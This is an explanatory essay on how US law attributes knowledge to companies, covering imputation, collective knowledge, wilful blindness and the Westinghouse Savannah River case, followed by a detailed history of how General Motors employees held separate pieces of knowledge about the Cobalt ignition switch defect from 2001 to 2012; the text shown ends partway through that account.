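# Collective knowledge and fragmented corporate knowledge: the General Motors ignition switch case and its lessons for AI companies

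## What it means to say that a company knew

For more than a decade, engineers, crash investigators and lawyers at General Motors each knew something about an ignition switch that could slip out of its running position while a car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company kept acting as if the cars had no safety defect and didn't recall them until 2014. A year later it signed a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file charges but later drop them if the company keeps to the terms. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis notes in *Corporate Criminal Minds* (2016) that General Motors admitted in the agreement that it had hidden fatal flaws in the switch. Prosecutors charged no individual employee. The lead prosecutor told critics who wanted such charges that criminal intent can be hard to prove.

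Knowledge is fragmented when different people or systems hold facts that together reveal a danger, but nobody combines them. This may lead to institutional ignorance, in which an organization fails to act on what its members collectively know. Whether either term fits General Motors depends on what it means for a company to know something. The meaning isn't obvious, because a company has no mind apart from the minds of the people in it.

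Courts still have to decide what a company knew. Most crimes require a guilty state of mind, and so do fraud claims, where lawyers call it scienter. Many duties to warn a regulator begin only when a company knows of a danger. A company that could never know anything could never break these laws, however much its staff knew. But if a company automatically knew everything that any employee had noticed, a firm of 200,000 people would be guilty of an offense on most days.

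### How an employee's knowledge becomes the company's

The American rule for crimes comes from a case about freight rates for sugar. In 1904 the New York Central railway's published rate from New York to Detroit was 23 cents per 100 pounds, or 21 cents in June. To stop a Detroit dealer, W. H. Edgar & Son, from sending its sugar by water, the railway's traffic managers agreed by letter with the sugar refiners that the dealer would in effect pay 18 cents. The shippers paid the full rate and then claimed back the difference. The federal Elkins Act of 1903 prohibited such rebates and treated an agent's act on the job as the railway's own. A jury convicted both the railway and its assistant traffic manager on six counts. The manager was fined $6,000 and the railway $108,000.

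In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), the railway argued that its fine punished innocent stockholders, and that neither they nor the board had authorized a crime or could lawfully have done so. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. Civil courts already made employers pay for wrongs that their agents committed on the job and for the employer's benefit, even against express orders, and the justices thought they were going "only a step farther" in allowing criminal penalties. The ruling let prosecutors attribute to a corporation the "knowledge and purposes" of agents who acted within their authority. The court's reasons were practical, since nobody had managed to enforce the laws against rebates while only individuals faced punishment and the railways kept the business.

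In law, imputation means treating an employee's knowledge or intent as the company's. US courts decide when to do this under the rule of respondeat superior, by which a company is liable for wrongs that its employees commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

Diamantis thinks the rule makes companies liable in some cases where it shouldn't and fails to in others where it should. One rogue employee can make his employer criminally liable even while he is cheating it. In a case involving the fruit growers' company Sun-Diamond, a lobbyist defrauded the company to make illegal payments to politicians who were his friends, and an appeals court upheld charges against Sun-Diamond because he might also have meant, however confusedly, to help it. But a company can escape liability when it is so large and its records so scattered that nobody can find the employee whose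 guilt it is supposed to share. Over a long enough period, the people who knew have moved to other posts, retired or lost their jobs.

A further gap, which matters more for General Motors, is that imputation attributes one person's knowledge to the company but doesn't combine what different people know. The sugar case didn't raise this problem because the same traffic managers set the published rate and agreed the rebate, as their letters proved. Connor Elliott, a law student, argues in *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* that this left an obvious loophole, since managers could escape liability by dividing the work so that no single employee knew enough to be guilty.

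### One certificate, two employees

*How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael, 2026) gives an example of the problem. Employee A certifies to a government agency that the company has no conflict of interest with a contractor. Employee B knows there is a conflict but doesn't know about the certificate. The company has told the government something false, and the question is whether it lied.

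If employee A makes a false statement believing it to be true, and employee B knows the truth but says nothing, the company is probably not guilty under respondeat superior of the federal offence of making false statements. Prosecutors must show that at least one employee satisfied every element of the crime, which includes making the statement knowingly and wilfully.

Whether a company knew something then depends on what kind of knowledge the law in question requires. *Actual knowledge* is awareness of the fact itself. In *Intel v. Sulyma*, a 2020 pension case, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff has it when he "actually is aware of the relevant facts, not when he should be", as Benefits Law Advisor's *The Supreme Court Defines Actual Knowledge* (2020) reports. Someone who receives a disclosure but never reads it does not necessarily have actual knowledge of its contents, according to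 the summary of the holding in SCOTUSblog's *Intel Corp. Investment Policy Committee v. Sulyma* (2020). So even if B had sent A a memo about the conflict, A might lack actual knowledge if A never opened it, and a fact can be in a company's files for years without anyone being aware of it. The justices were interpreting one pension statute, though, and courts may treat an unread memo differently under other laws.

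*Constructive knowledge* is what a person or company should have known, and the law treats it as known. If, before signing, a careful officer in A's place would have asked the people who dealt with the contractor, then A had constructive knowledge of the conflict, and through A so did the company. This is roughly the standard of negligence, and it is normally too weak to support an accusation of fraud.

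*Recklessness* requires more than negligence. According to the law firm Harness IP (2011), a reckless person knows of a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead, whereas a negligent person should have known of a risk but did not. If A knows that the contractor's own staff are helping to draft the project on which the contractor will bid, and signs anyway without asking anyone, that looks reckless. It could be enough under the False Claims Act, the federal law against cheating the government out of money, which covers "reckless disregard" of the truth. The D.C. Circuit (2010), a federal appeals court in Washington, equates that phrase with "aggravated gross negligence", so ordinary carelessness is not enough.

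*Wilful blindness* means deliberately avoiding confirmation of a fact that one believes is probably true. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Global-Tech Appliances*, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A would meet both requirements if A were almost certain of the conflict and told B's department to keep its contractor files away from the certifying office, but merely failing to ask would not be enough. Courts can treat wilful blindness as equivalent to actual knowledge. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggested that this might apply in every federal criminal case that requires proof of knowledge, although *Global-Tech* was a civil patent dispute.

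None of these helps with the original example, in which A suspects nothing and has no particular reason to. The *collective knowledge doctrine* helps to some extent, because it treats a company as knowing the sum of what its employees know, even if no single employee knows all of it. Under this doctrine, A's company knew that it had filed the certificate and knew the facts that made it false. The best-known version of the doctrine is a jury instruction that an appeals court approved in 1987, in the prosecution of a bank.

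That still does not make the company a liar, because the crime requires a wilful falsehood. To prove one, a prosecutor would need *collective intent*, the claim that a company can have a guilty purpose that no single employee had. Courts have mostly rejected it. Nyquist and colleagues, who work at a firm that defends companies, object that it would convict companies on weaker proof of guilt than individuals. The objection seems right, but it does not address the gap that Elliott describes. The US Justice Department has recently moved closer to the defence lawyers' position. In June 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then a senior official in its Criminal Division, said that foreign-bribery enforcement should focus on individual misconduct and not on collective knowledge theories. In December he spoke against holding companies liable for diffuse knowledge, while allowing for exceptions.

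### What happened in the real case

Nyquist and colleagues base their example loosely on a real dispute, which the company lost. Westinghouse ran much of the Savannah River nuclear site for the US Department of Energy. In 1992 it wanted to hire an outside firm, General Physics, to train staff for a radioactive waste plant. Kirkpatrick, a General Physics employee already working inside Westinghouse, helped prepare the confidential bidding documents and then helped his own firm write its bid. General Physics certified that it had no conflict of interest, and William Bowers, a Westinghouse procurement specialist, passed the certificate on to the government.

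Westinghouse argued that no single employee had known about both the conflict and the certificate. Bowers knew about the certificate but not about any conflict. James Smith, the manager in charge, presumably knew about the conflict but not that Westinghouse had submitted a certificate. A and B's employer would make the same defence. Judge Shedd rejected it for the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, in *US ex rel. Edwin P. Harrison v. Westinghouse Savannah River Company* (2003). He wrote that if one person had to know about both the wrongdoing and the certification, companies would set up separate certifying offices that did nothing except sign. It was enough that one person, Smith, knew all the facts that made the certificate false, and that Bowers had sent it, which nobody disputed. The Fourth Circuit left the trial court's $195,000 penalty in place.

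Shedd insisted that this was not collective knowledge. In a case of collective knowledge, he explained, Smith would have known only that General Physics had seen confidential documents, a second employee only about the bid, and a third only about the certificate. What each employee knew would have been innocent on its own. The court did not need to decide whether a plaintiff could combine what separate employees knew, and it declined to adopt the doctrine.

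The answer for A and B therefore depends on how much B knows, which the short version of the example leaves out. If B knows that the contractor is bidding and that its bid is tainted, the Fourth Circuit's reasoning would make the company liable in a civil False Claims Act suit, even though B never heard of the certificate. On the same facts, the company might still be acquitted of a criminal charge of wilful false statement, so whether it "knew" can depend on the statute.

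### Concealment, chosen ignorance and fragmented knowledge

When a company fails to act on a danger that its employees knew about, at least three different things may have happened. In concealment, someone knows all the relevant facts and keeps them from people entitled to know. In chosen ignorance, someone suspects what the facts would show and deliberately avoids finding out. In fragmented knowledge, different employees know different facts and nobody puts them together, but nobody is hiding the danger or deliberately avoiding learning about it either.

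All three look alike from outside, because regulators hear nothing and the files turn out to have contained the answer. But they differ in blame and call for different remedies. Better internal reporting, for example, does little about an executive who is hiding the report. Congress made a similar distinction when it amended the False Claims Act in 1986. The Senate committee wanted to reach "ostrich-like" officers who insulate themselves from what their subordinates know, but not to punish honest mistakes. The D.C. Circuit accordingly treated a mere communication failure as innocent.

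The most useful evidence shows who knew all the relevant facts, and when. Finding it means asking what each employee had seen by a given date, because a list of everything known somewhere in the company proves very little. In the Westinghouse case, the evidence pointed to Smith, who had graded the General Physics bid. Bowers had cautioned him to keep contractors' staff away from confidential material, and another employee had warned him that Kirkpatrick had access to it. Smith denied that Kirkpatrick had such access, but he testified that he knew access would create a conflict. From this, the jury could infer that he knew of the conflict. Even someone who has all the relevant reports, such as an engineer, may honestly fail to see what they show when read together.

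It also helps to know **who gained from not asking**. The defendants in *Global-Tech* copied a deep fryer sold abroad, which they chose because they knew it would not usually carry US patent markings. They then asked a lawyer to confirm that their product infringed no patent, without telling him it was a copy. According to Harness IP, the justices could think of no motive for that silence except to be able to claim ignorance later. But gain alone is weak evidence, because almost every manufacturer, including innocent ones, saves money for a while by not discovering a defect. Motive is also not legally required, at least under the False Claims Act. When Westinghouse pointed out that it had no financial reason to favour General Physics, the court replied that the plaintiff did not have to prove one. Motive becomes useful evidence when the person who benefits could have asked and took some step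 to avoid asking.

That step usually distinguishes chosen ignorance from fragmented knowledge, so it is important to find out whether anyone blocked the flow of information. An instruction to keep something out of writing would be evidence of this, as would a reporting line that someone cut after the first bad report. The company's structure can also be evidence. According to the D.C. Circuit, a plaintiff may establish deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard by proving that a contractor's structure kept the contractor from learning the truth. But large companies have good reasons to divide up knowledge, and it can be hard to tell whether a silo was built for efficiency or deniability.

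Elliott doubts that wilful blindness makes sense for a whole company. If the employees already have the knowledge, he argues, it is contradictory to say that the company is avoiding it. This contradiction seems to arise only if one treats the company as a single mind. It disappears if one asks which executive avoided which fact, as Elliott accepts for cases in which the evidence points to a specific individual. Cases in which it points to nobody are harder. He cites William Black's work on firms organized so that crimes will result without anyone agreeing to commit them. For these firms, he would have courts examine what information the law required the company to collect, and whether its procedures, as staff really used them, could have collected it. His test would spare a tax firm that filed a false return because the one employee who knew of the error was out sick, but only if the lapse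 went against the firm's normal practice. The test seems sensible, but it detects a badly built company and cannot show whether anybody wanted the company built that way.

Fragmented knowledge and concealment can also occur one after the other in the same company. Employees may each hold some of the facts for years before anyone puts them together, and concealment can begin only then. General Motors' admission that it hid the flaws in its switch therefore doesn't establish what its employees understood before anyone there had connected the facts.

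## What different people at General Motors knew, 2001 to 2011

A car's engine runs while the ignition key is in the Run position and shuts down if the key turns to Accessory or Off. In the switch that General Motors put into its small cars from 2002, a spring and a small part called the detent plunger held the key in position. The company's specification required a torque, or twisting force, of at least 15 newton-centimetres to move the key from Run to Accessory. This is equivalent to a push of 5 newtons (about the weight of half a kilogram) applied 3 centimetres from the axis. The switches in the cars turned with less, so a driver's knee could knock the key out of Run, and a heavy key ring made this more likely.

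The key's design made the problem worse. The key ring hung in a slot, so it could slide away from the axis of rotation, where the same pull produces more torque. A round hole would have kept it closer to the axis.

When the key slipped out of Run in a moving car, the engine stopped and the driver lost power assistance for steering and braking. The sensing diagnostic module, a small computer that controls the airbags, also lost power, so the airbags might not inflate in a crash when they should have. Engineers call this non-deployment. General Motors has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the switch may have caused or contributed to non-deployment. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) puts the deaths attributed to the switch by the summer of 2015 at more than 100.

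General Motors admitted most of the facts in this section in a Statement of Facts that prosecutors filed with the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). A second account comes from Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor whom the company hired in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. In his *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014), he told a Senate committee that his team had interviewed more than 230 witnesses and had free access to the company's documents. His law firm also represented General Motors in the criminal case, and critics dispute some of his conclusions.

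The switch is dangerous because the key slips easily out of Run, and the airbags may not work when it does. Anyone who knew both facts could have predicted the deaths without reading any crash reports. By the middle of 2005, each fact was known to people at General Motors, but neither account identifies anyone there who connected the two before 2012.

| Date | Fact | Who had it | What stayed unconnected |
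|---|---|---|---|
| 2001–02 | The switch failed its torque tests, and an engineer approved it anyway | The engineer in charge of the switch; the supplier | Staff investigating the Cobalt did not learn of the approval until 2013 |
| By 2001 | Turning the key out of Run cuts power to the airbag module | Certain employees | Engineers who studied the stalls in 2004–05 did not know it |
| 2004–05 | A bump from a knee can turn the key and stall the car | Test drivers, engineers, two safety executives, journalists | The engineers and executives did not realize that the airbags lost power too |
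| From July 2005 | Crashed Cobalts had recorded their power as Accessory or Off | Crash files; an airbag engineer from 2007; company lawyers by 2009 | By mid-2011 nobody had traced these readings to the switch's low torque |
| April 2006 | New cars got a stronger switch with the old part number | The engineer in charge of the switch; some other engineers | Airbag investigators could not explain why newer cars seemed unaffected |
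| February 2007 | A Wisconsin police report linked the key position to an airbag failure | The police; General Motors' own files | Lawyers and engineers on airbag cases did not learn of it until about 2014 |
| April 2007 | An Indiana University report made the same link and cited the company's own bulletin | Researchers outside the company | A company lawyer sent it to colleagues in July 2012 |

### A switch that failed its own tests

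In July 2001 an internal report on the Saturn Ion, the first car to use the switch, noted "low detent plunger force". According to Lincoln Daily News (2014), the file recorded that newer parts had solved the problem, and the company closed the matter that November. In December the supplier delivered another batch and told General Motors that many of the switches were still below the torque specification, so a colleague who looked up the closed report would have been wrongly reassured.

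The engineer in charge of the switch knew it was too weak. In early 2002 the supplier confirmed this by email and warned him that strengthening the switch could strain other components, cause delays and raise costs. He replied that he was "tired of the switch from hell". He didn't want to slow production or compromise the switch's electrical performance, so he told the supplier to "maintain present course". In March he recommended the same switch for the Chevrolet Cobalt, which went on sale in 2004.

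One person knew from the start that the part did not meet its specification. It is less clear whether he knew it was dangerous. Electronic Design's *Report details engineering's role in GM Cobalt switch defect* describes the original torque target as part of the specification for the switch's "tactile characteristics", or how it felt to turn. An engineer who thought of the target this way could have seen a failed test as a quality problem rather than a safety problem, and there is nothing about airbags in the emails that General Motors admitted to. But he did know that anyone who relied on the specification would be misled.

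If the Center for Auto Safety is right about the design, GM had a stronger ignition switch available before it sold the first car with the weaker one. The advocacy group, a harsh critic of Valukas, points out in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) that his report confirmed that in 2001 the supplier had designed one switch with a short plunger and another with a long one. GM used the short one and quietly changed to the long one five years later. The group complains that Valukas never established who made the original choice.

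### Why engineers decided that a stall was not a safety problem

Customers began to complain almost as soon as the Ion went on sale. General Motors employees who drove early Ions and Cobalts reported stalls too, and some of them worked out that the key was turning too easily. Journalists covering the Cobalt's launch had the same experience. In November 2004 the company opened an engineering inquiry into whether to change the design for new cars, the first of six such inquiries over five years.

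The engineers considered several fixes. The Truth About Cars' *Too Big To Fail, Too Confused To Operate* (2014), which analysed 619 pages of the company's engineering documents, reports that they classed a plastic insert for the key as only "containment" and an additional detent as a "partial solution". They called moving the switch higher up the steering column and using gears to turn it the "sure solution". Valukas's *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (2014) records that a presentation to one of the reviewing committees on 1 March 2005 listed two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch itself. The company closed the inquiry that month without acting. Its engineers had concluded that every fix would take too long and cost too much, that none would completely prevent the key from turning, and that none was "an acceptable business case".

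The engineer responsible for the Cobalt's overall performance disagreed but was overruled. Even without knowing anything about the airbags, he thought that a sudden loss of power steering and power brakes could be a safety problem, and that the company should fix it whatever the cost.

In May 2005 a brand quality manager opened a second inquiry, noting that the company was having to buy back Cobalts from customers because of the problem. The engineers agreed to replace the slot in the key with a hole on 2007 models, then dropped the idea. The change would have cost less than a dollar a car and significantly reduced the number of shutoffs.

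General Motors staff may have closed one inquiry on a false premise. A company slide among the papers of the U.S. House of Representatives (2014) lists an October 2004 report that the key turned easily and might move while someone was driving. Staff closed the inquiry under a code meaning that the part met requirements, but the supplier's tests contradicted this. The slide doesn't identify who chose the code, so the choice could have been an honest mistake or a misleading answer from someone who knew the part didn't meet requirements.

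In June 2005 the director of vehicle safety and the senior manager of Product Investigations, the group responsible for problems in cars already on the road, drove a Cobalt and found that a driver's knee could easily turn it off. The company issued a statement that this could happen "in rare cases" and advised drivers to remove nonessential items from their key rings. The investigations manager and the senior lawyer who advised engineers on safety and recalls both approved the wording. When a newspaper asked for more information, the company answered that it did not consider the problem a safety issue. A writer for the Cleveland *Plain Dealer* ridiculed the idea that it wasn't one.

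Product Investigations also looked into the matter that summer, opening a Cobalt stall investigation on 23 June and closing it on 28 June, according to the slide in the House papers. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that a product safety team tried to reproduce drivers' complaints by driving around a company parking lot. The team took the problem to a weekly review meeting, the first stage of the company's recall process, where the people in charge decided it wasn't a safety concern and needn't go further.

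They reasoned that drivers could still get a stalled car to the side of the road, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014). Valukas found that the company came to see the stalls as "annoying but not particularly problematic". This view had some basis. Drivers can still steer and stop a stalled car, with more effort, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, agreed that not every stall was a safety defect.

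Fragmented knowledge explains why engineers at General Motors underestimated the danger of the ignition switch, but it doesn't explain why they tolerated the part of the danger that they understood. The Center for Auto Safety points to a 1976 federal court ruling against the company, which treated a sudden loss of engine power as an obvious hazard, and to more than 300 recalls for stalling across the industry. In March 2010, General Motors recalled Cobalts for an unrelated fault in the power steering and acknowledged that losing steering assistance was a safety defect by itself. The ignition switch also caused drivers to lose steering assistance, and many people in the company had known this since at least 2004. By its own 2010 standard, General Motors could have recalled the cars without discovering the link to the airbags.

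Cost may partly explain why engineers treated the stalls as an inconvenience rather than a safety problem. CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014) reports that employees heard both that cost was irrelevant when safety was at issue and that "cost is everything". An engineer who called the stalls a safety problem could therefore have asked for almost any remedy, while one who called them an inconvenience had to justify spending less than a dollar a car. Valukas argued that engineers debated costs because they had failed to recognize a safety defect. This is plausible, but cost could also have influenced how they classified the problem, since treating it as an inconvenience was cheaper.

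Valukas told the Senate that "amazingly" the engineers investigating the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 didn't understand that the airbags would fail. In February 2005 the company sent its dealers a preliminary notice warning of "Engine Stalls" and "Loss of Electrical Systems". The engineers could have found out about the airbags by asking which electrical systems were lost. One of the two committees that reviewed the possible fixes included engineers who worked on different parts of the vehicle, partly so that they would recognize when a fault in one part affected another.

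### The bulletin without the word "stall"

In November 2005 the company replaced the dealer notice with a formal service bulletin. It told dealers to respond to complaints by giving customers an insert that turned the slot in the key into a hole. Both documents mentioned a loss of electrical systems, but only the notice used the word "stall". The bulletin called the problem "inadvertent turning off", so a dealer who searched for "stall", the word most customers would use, wouldn't have found it.

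The investigations manager, who controlled the wording of such bulletins, ordered staff to leave the word out to avoid attracting NHTSA's attention. General Motors had been meeting with NHTSA that year to argue that stalls did not necessarily require a recall, and its staff knew that the agency was sensitive about stalls.

This was concealment, but it concerned the stalling rather than the airbag failures that killed people. The manager seems to have believed that stalling was not a safety defect, and to have feared that the regulator would disagree. Nothing in the company's admissions suggests that he knew about the airbag problem in 2005. Even so, a regulator informed about the stalling might have asked which systems shut down with the engine.

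Between 2005 and 2014, only about 430 customers received the key insert described in the bulletin, whereas the recalls of early 2014 covered more than 2 million vehicles. An engineer involved in the decision to change the key on new Cobalts wrote that the issue had been around "since man first lumbered out of [the] sea". The company did not make that change until the 2010 model year.

### A new switch under the old part number

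By the spring of 2006 many colleagues had complained to the engineer in charge of the switch. In April he approved a replacement that had a longer plunger and took much more torque to turn. But he directed that the new switch keep the old part number, against accepted practice at General Motors, so nobody could tell a new switch from an old one without taking it apart. Later cars were safer, but the company did nothing about those already on the road.

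A new part number for the changed switch would have given investigators a more useful clue than most of the crash reports did. By August 2011 the engineer who tracked airbag failures had noticed that they seemed to affect Cobalts from the 2005 to 2007 model years and not later ones. Someone who knew that the switch had changed in 2006 would have suspected it immediately, but investigators who believed that all the cars had the same switch had a reason to look elsewhere. Valukas blames the unchanged part number for years of confusion.

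Valukas describes the engineer's decision as concealing the change, and it certainly had that effect. It is harder to judge from the events of 2006 alone whether he meant to conceal it, although his later denials to investigators suggest that he did. Other engineers knew about the new switch, and the company's records mentioned it. In March 2007 someone working on a different problem with the Ion noted that the engineer had increased the plunger's force the previous April, but the note was in a file that people investigating airbags were unlikely to check.

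### Crash records that pointed to the key

The first deaths left little evidence. In July 2004 a 37-year-old mother died in an Ion after her airbags failed to deploy. In November a passenger died in another Ion, and the driver pleaded guilty to negligent homicide. The Ion's airbag module could not record anything after the car lost power, so its data did not explain either crash.

The Cobalt's module recorded more, including whether the car's power mode was Run, Accessory or Off. In July 2005, a month after the company had said the problem wasn't a safety issue, a 16-year-old girl died in Maryland when her Cobalt's airbags failed to deploy. The module had recorded the power mode as Accessory. General Motors learned of the crash at about the time it happened.

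Outsiders were the first to explain such a crash. After two teenagers died in a Cobalt in Wisconsin in October 2006, the police officer who examined the car wrote in his report that the switch seemed to have been in Accessory, which had prevented the airbags from deploying. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same explanation in April 2007, and they also cited General Motors' service bulletin, which they had found despite its wording. They had one wrecked car and a document that the company had sent to its own dealers, so they didn't need special access or years of data. They seem to have needed mainly the job of explaining a single crash from beginning to end.

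In the spring of 2007 NHTSA raised with General Motors the high number of airbag complaints in Cobalts and Ions, and asked about the Maryland crash. An engineer with airbag expertise, who worked mainly with the company's lawyers, began tracking the cases. In May the subject reached the right group, Product Investigations, which put Cobalt airbag failures on the agenda of the weekly review but then did nothing more about them. The company had dismissed the stalls at the same meeting two years before.

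After another crash killed two people in September 2008, General Motors sent the car's module to its supplier. In May 2009 the supplier reported that the module had recorded Off at one point during the crash, and that this was one of two possible reasons for the airbag failure. A member of Product Investigations, a company lawyer and the airbag engineer all attended the meeting where the supplier explained its findings. It was a real warning, but the other possible explanation made it weaker than it looks in retrospect.

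By early 2011 company lawyers and the engineers who assisted them knew that the airbags depended on the key's position. A little over a year earlier, a 25-year-old nursing student had died in Tennessee in a Cobalt whose airbag module had recorded the ignition as Off. An engineer told the legal staff that in that position the module "powers down" and the airbags fail. They called the problem an "anomaly" and did not know why the key kept ending up in the wrong position. The engineers of 2005 had known that the key slipped, but not that this could disable the airbags.

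### Why nobody joined the facts

Knowledge of the ignition switch problem was fragmented partly because General Motors divided the work among groups that kept separate records. Engineers working on new cars ran the inquiries of 2004 and 2005, Product Investigations handled cars already on the road, and lawyers handled crashes after somebody made a claim. Each group could close its own file without settling the question for the others.

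Committees were supposed to bring the groups together. A proposed recall began with an investigation, then went to the weekly review, a team that gathered information, a committee that made a recommendation, and finally three vice presidents. Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", but that he could not identify any actual decision-maker, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) from NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors. A legal scholar who reviewed the affair for Jotwell thought that the elaborate procedures looked conscientious, but that with so many committees working on the same problem, nobody was responsible for solving it.

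Employees had names for the habits that resulted. The company's chief executive described the "GM nod" as when everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan, then leaves the room and does nothing (South China Morning Post, *GM's top brass spared as carmaker sacks 15*). In the "GM salute", people cross their arms and point at others to show that the responsibility belongs to someone else. GM Authority (2014), a site for enthusiasts of the company's cars, quotes a witness who described the salute to Valukas.

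These memorable phrases may have received more attention than they deserve as explanations. The nod fits what happened in May 2007, when the airbag problem entered the recall process and nobody followed up, but not what happened in 2005, when engineers considered specific fixes, rejected them and wrote down their reasons. A company that acted faster but held the same beliefs about stalling might have made the same bad decision sooner.

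Unread files did more harm. According to CNNMoney, Valukas found that the Wisconsin police report had been in the company's files since 2007, but the lawyers and engineers working on airbag failures did not learn of it until a few months before he finished his investigation. He also found that employees were overworked after staff cuts. An article about the affair in ACC Docket, a magazine for company lawyers, observed that in-house counsel in the US don't personally review every document in every claim, and that junior lawyers tend to go through normal channels rather than raise an alarm unless they are nearly certain of a problem. These practices are ordinary in a busy legal department, but they meant that a sentence in a police report could go unnoticed for seven years.

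In 2008 General Motors gave employees a presentation on how to write about problems, which may have taught them to avoid words that would have helped identify safety problems. The ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* reports that employees were to replace "problem" with "issue, condition, matter", "safety" with "potential safety implications", and "defect" with "does not perform to design". Design Engineering's *The 68 words GM engineers shouldn't use* reports that the document warned that "defect" could be "regarded as a legal admission". The document's list of words to avoid also included "dangerous", "always" and "never".

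General Motors was wary of its own documents because they had been used against it in court. Jennings and Trautman recount how a company engineer calculated in 1973 what deaths in fuel fires cost General Motors per car. An in-house lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that it could be among the most damaging documents the company might ever have to produce. Both documents were central to a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu. A judge later reduced the award. Some of the 2008 advice on wording was sensible, since an exact description of a fault is more useful than an alarming adjective. But a reader in another department is less likely to notice a problem if an engineer writes that a switch "does not perform to design" instead of calling it defective.

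Still, the presentation cannot explain the decisions of 2004 and 2005, because it came in 2008. It could have affected how people wrote about the crashes afterward, but there is little evidence that its vocabulary hid the switch from any particular reader. The word missing from the service bulletin is much better evidence that wording hid the switch from readers, because we know who left it out and why.

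Discussing the defect only as an expense could also hide its danger. In 2009 a presentation to the then chief executive included the stalling problem, according to CNNMoney, but it dealt only with reducing the cost of warranty repairs and did not mention airbags. Valukas found that nobody had raised the issue at the highest levels of the company, according to Jalopnik's *GM's Scathing Internal Inquiry Is A Tale Of Bureaucratic Incompetence*, but the 2009 presentation had raised it as an expense. Jennings and Trautman see this as part of an old pattern. In the 1960s the president of General Motors seemed unaware that its Corvair was prone to lose control, even though the company faced more than 100 lawsuits and magazines had written about the problem.

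Fragmented knowledge explains the investigations manager's conduct least well. He had turned off a Cobalt with his knee in 2005 and had kept the word "stall" out of the bulletin. His group neglected the airbag complaints in 2007. Until 2011 he may not have known that the switch and airbag problems were connected. Product Investigations does not seem to have understood in 2005 that the airbags shut down with the engine, and nothing in the company's admissions shows that he saw the Wisconsin report. But on 27 July 2011 the airbag engineer showed him photographs of three of the worst Cobalt crashes and pointed out that in many such cases the module had recorded the ignition position as Accessory or Off. From that day, one person at General Motors had seen both the slipping key and evidence of the crashes in which it mattered.

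## How General Motors delayed the recall after the cause was found, 2011 to 2014

Lawyers at General Motors called the meeting of 27 July 2011 with Product Investigations, something they did not normally do. The lawyer in charge of airbag claims had seen several Cobalt cases and worried that the group was neglecting them. Before the meeting, the investigations manager wrote to a colleague that the problem was "ugly" and would make for "a difficult investigation", according to the facts that General Motors admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice. His boss, the safety director, also attended, as did the senior lawyer who advised engineers on safety and recalls.

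Nobody at the meeting yet blamed the switch's low torque for the Accessory and Off readings in the crashed cars, even though the manager had been on the 2005 test drive that showed how easily a driver's knee could turn off a Cobalt. The manager assigned an investigator, who had made little progress by March 2012, when the airbag lawyer called a second meeting. The investigator complained that he needed more help from electrical engineers. He suspected an electrical "bounce" in the switch, which might have made the modules record Accessory or Off when nobody had moved the key.

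### From fish scales to a confirmed cause

Two weeks later a group of engineers went to a salvage yard to look for the electrical fault. One of them noticed how easily the key turned in a 2006 Cobalt. They sent a colleague to a bait and tackle shop for scales for weighing fish, and used them to measure the force needed to turn the switches in that car and others. An electrical engineer wrote down the results, then searched the company's records and found the 2005 service bulletin and customer complaints about keys that turned too easily.

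The next day he told his boss that the key was probably slipping out of Run and disabling the airbags, and his boss told the investigations manager and the safety lawyer that same day. Nobody at General Motors is known to have connected the two facts earlier, though connecting them had taken only a cheap instrument and a search of the company's files. Around the same time, lawyers for a woman badly hurt in a Virginia crash found the same bulletin and reached the same conclusion.

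On 23 April, about three weeks after he heard the news, the investigations manager wrote to colleagues that he had "not heard of" complaints about low torque since 2005. We can't tell from one email whether he was lying, had forgotten or hadn't absorbed what he was told. His group did not take the matter to the weekly review, the first stage of the recall process. In 2005 it had taken the stalling problem to that review within days, before anyone in the group understood that the airbags failed too. The investigator kept pressing the electrical engineers for other explanations.

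In May the safety lawyer asked a vice president to act as "Executive Champion" and push the matter forward. The vice president chaired a meeting on 15 May at which the electrical engineer named the switch as the cause. The safety lawyer, the safety director, the investigations manager and the investigator attended. The vice president encouraged them to confirm the theory with more scientific tests.

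The electrical engineer and the investigator confirmed this a week later, on 22 May, when they returned to a salvage yard with much better equipment and measured switches from several model years of Cobalts, Ions and other cars. The switches in most of the cars from model years 2003 to 2007 were below the company's torque specification, but those in cars built after some point in 2006 met it.

From then on, several people each knew both facts, so nobody had to combine what different employees knew. In September 2012 an engineer investigating the Cobalt wrote in an email that a driver's knee could turn the ignition off and that "the airbags will not deploy". David Friedman, then the acting head of NHTSA, quoted the email in *Remarks prepared for David Friedman* (2014) and added that senior executives had received detailed briefings at about the time it was written. According to MPR News, Valukas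 found that top executives, including the chief executive, Mary Barra, did not know about the switch until December 2013. Both accounts could be right if the briefings reached vice presidents but nobody above them.

### The X-ray photographs

The investigators still couldn't explain why the later cars had stronger switches. In early 2012 the investigator asked the engineer in charge of the switch whether a change might explain it, and the engineer denied any relevant change. He had ordered such a change himself in 2006 and kept the old part number. A few engineers in other departments had received copies of emails about the new part, Insurance Journal reports, but Valukas suggested that they had simply not processed the information.

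The investigators could have settled the question by opening an old switch and a new one and comparing them, but they never did. Jalopnik notes that an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer made the comparison instead. The lawyer represented the family of a 29-year-old woman who had died in Georgia in March 2010. He argued that the switch had made her lose control of her Cobalt, and he asked whether the switch's design had ever changed. General Motors denied any change that would affect the torque.

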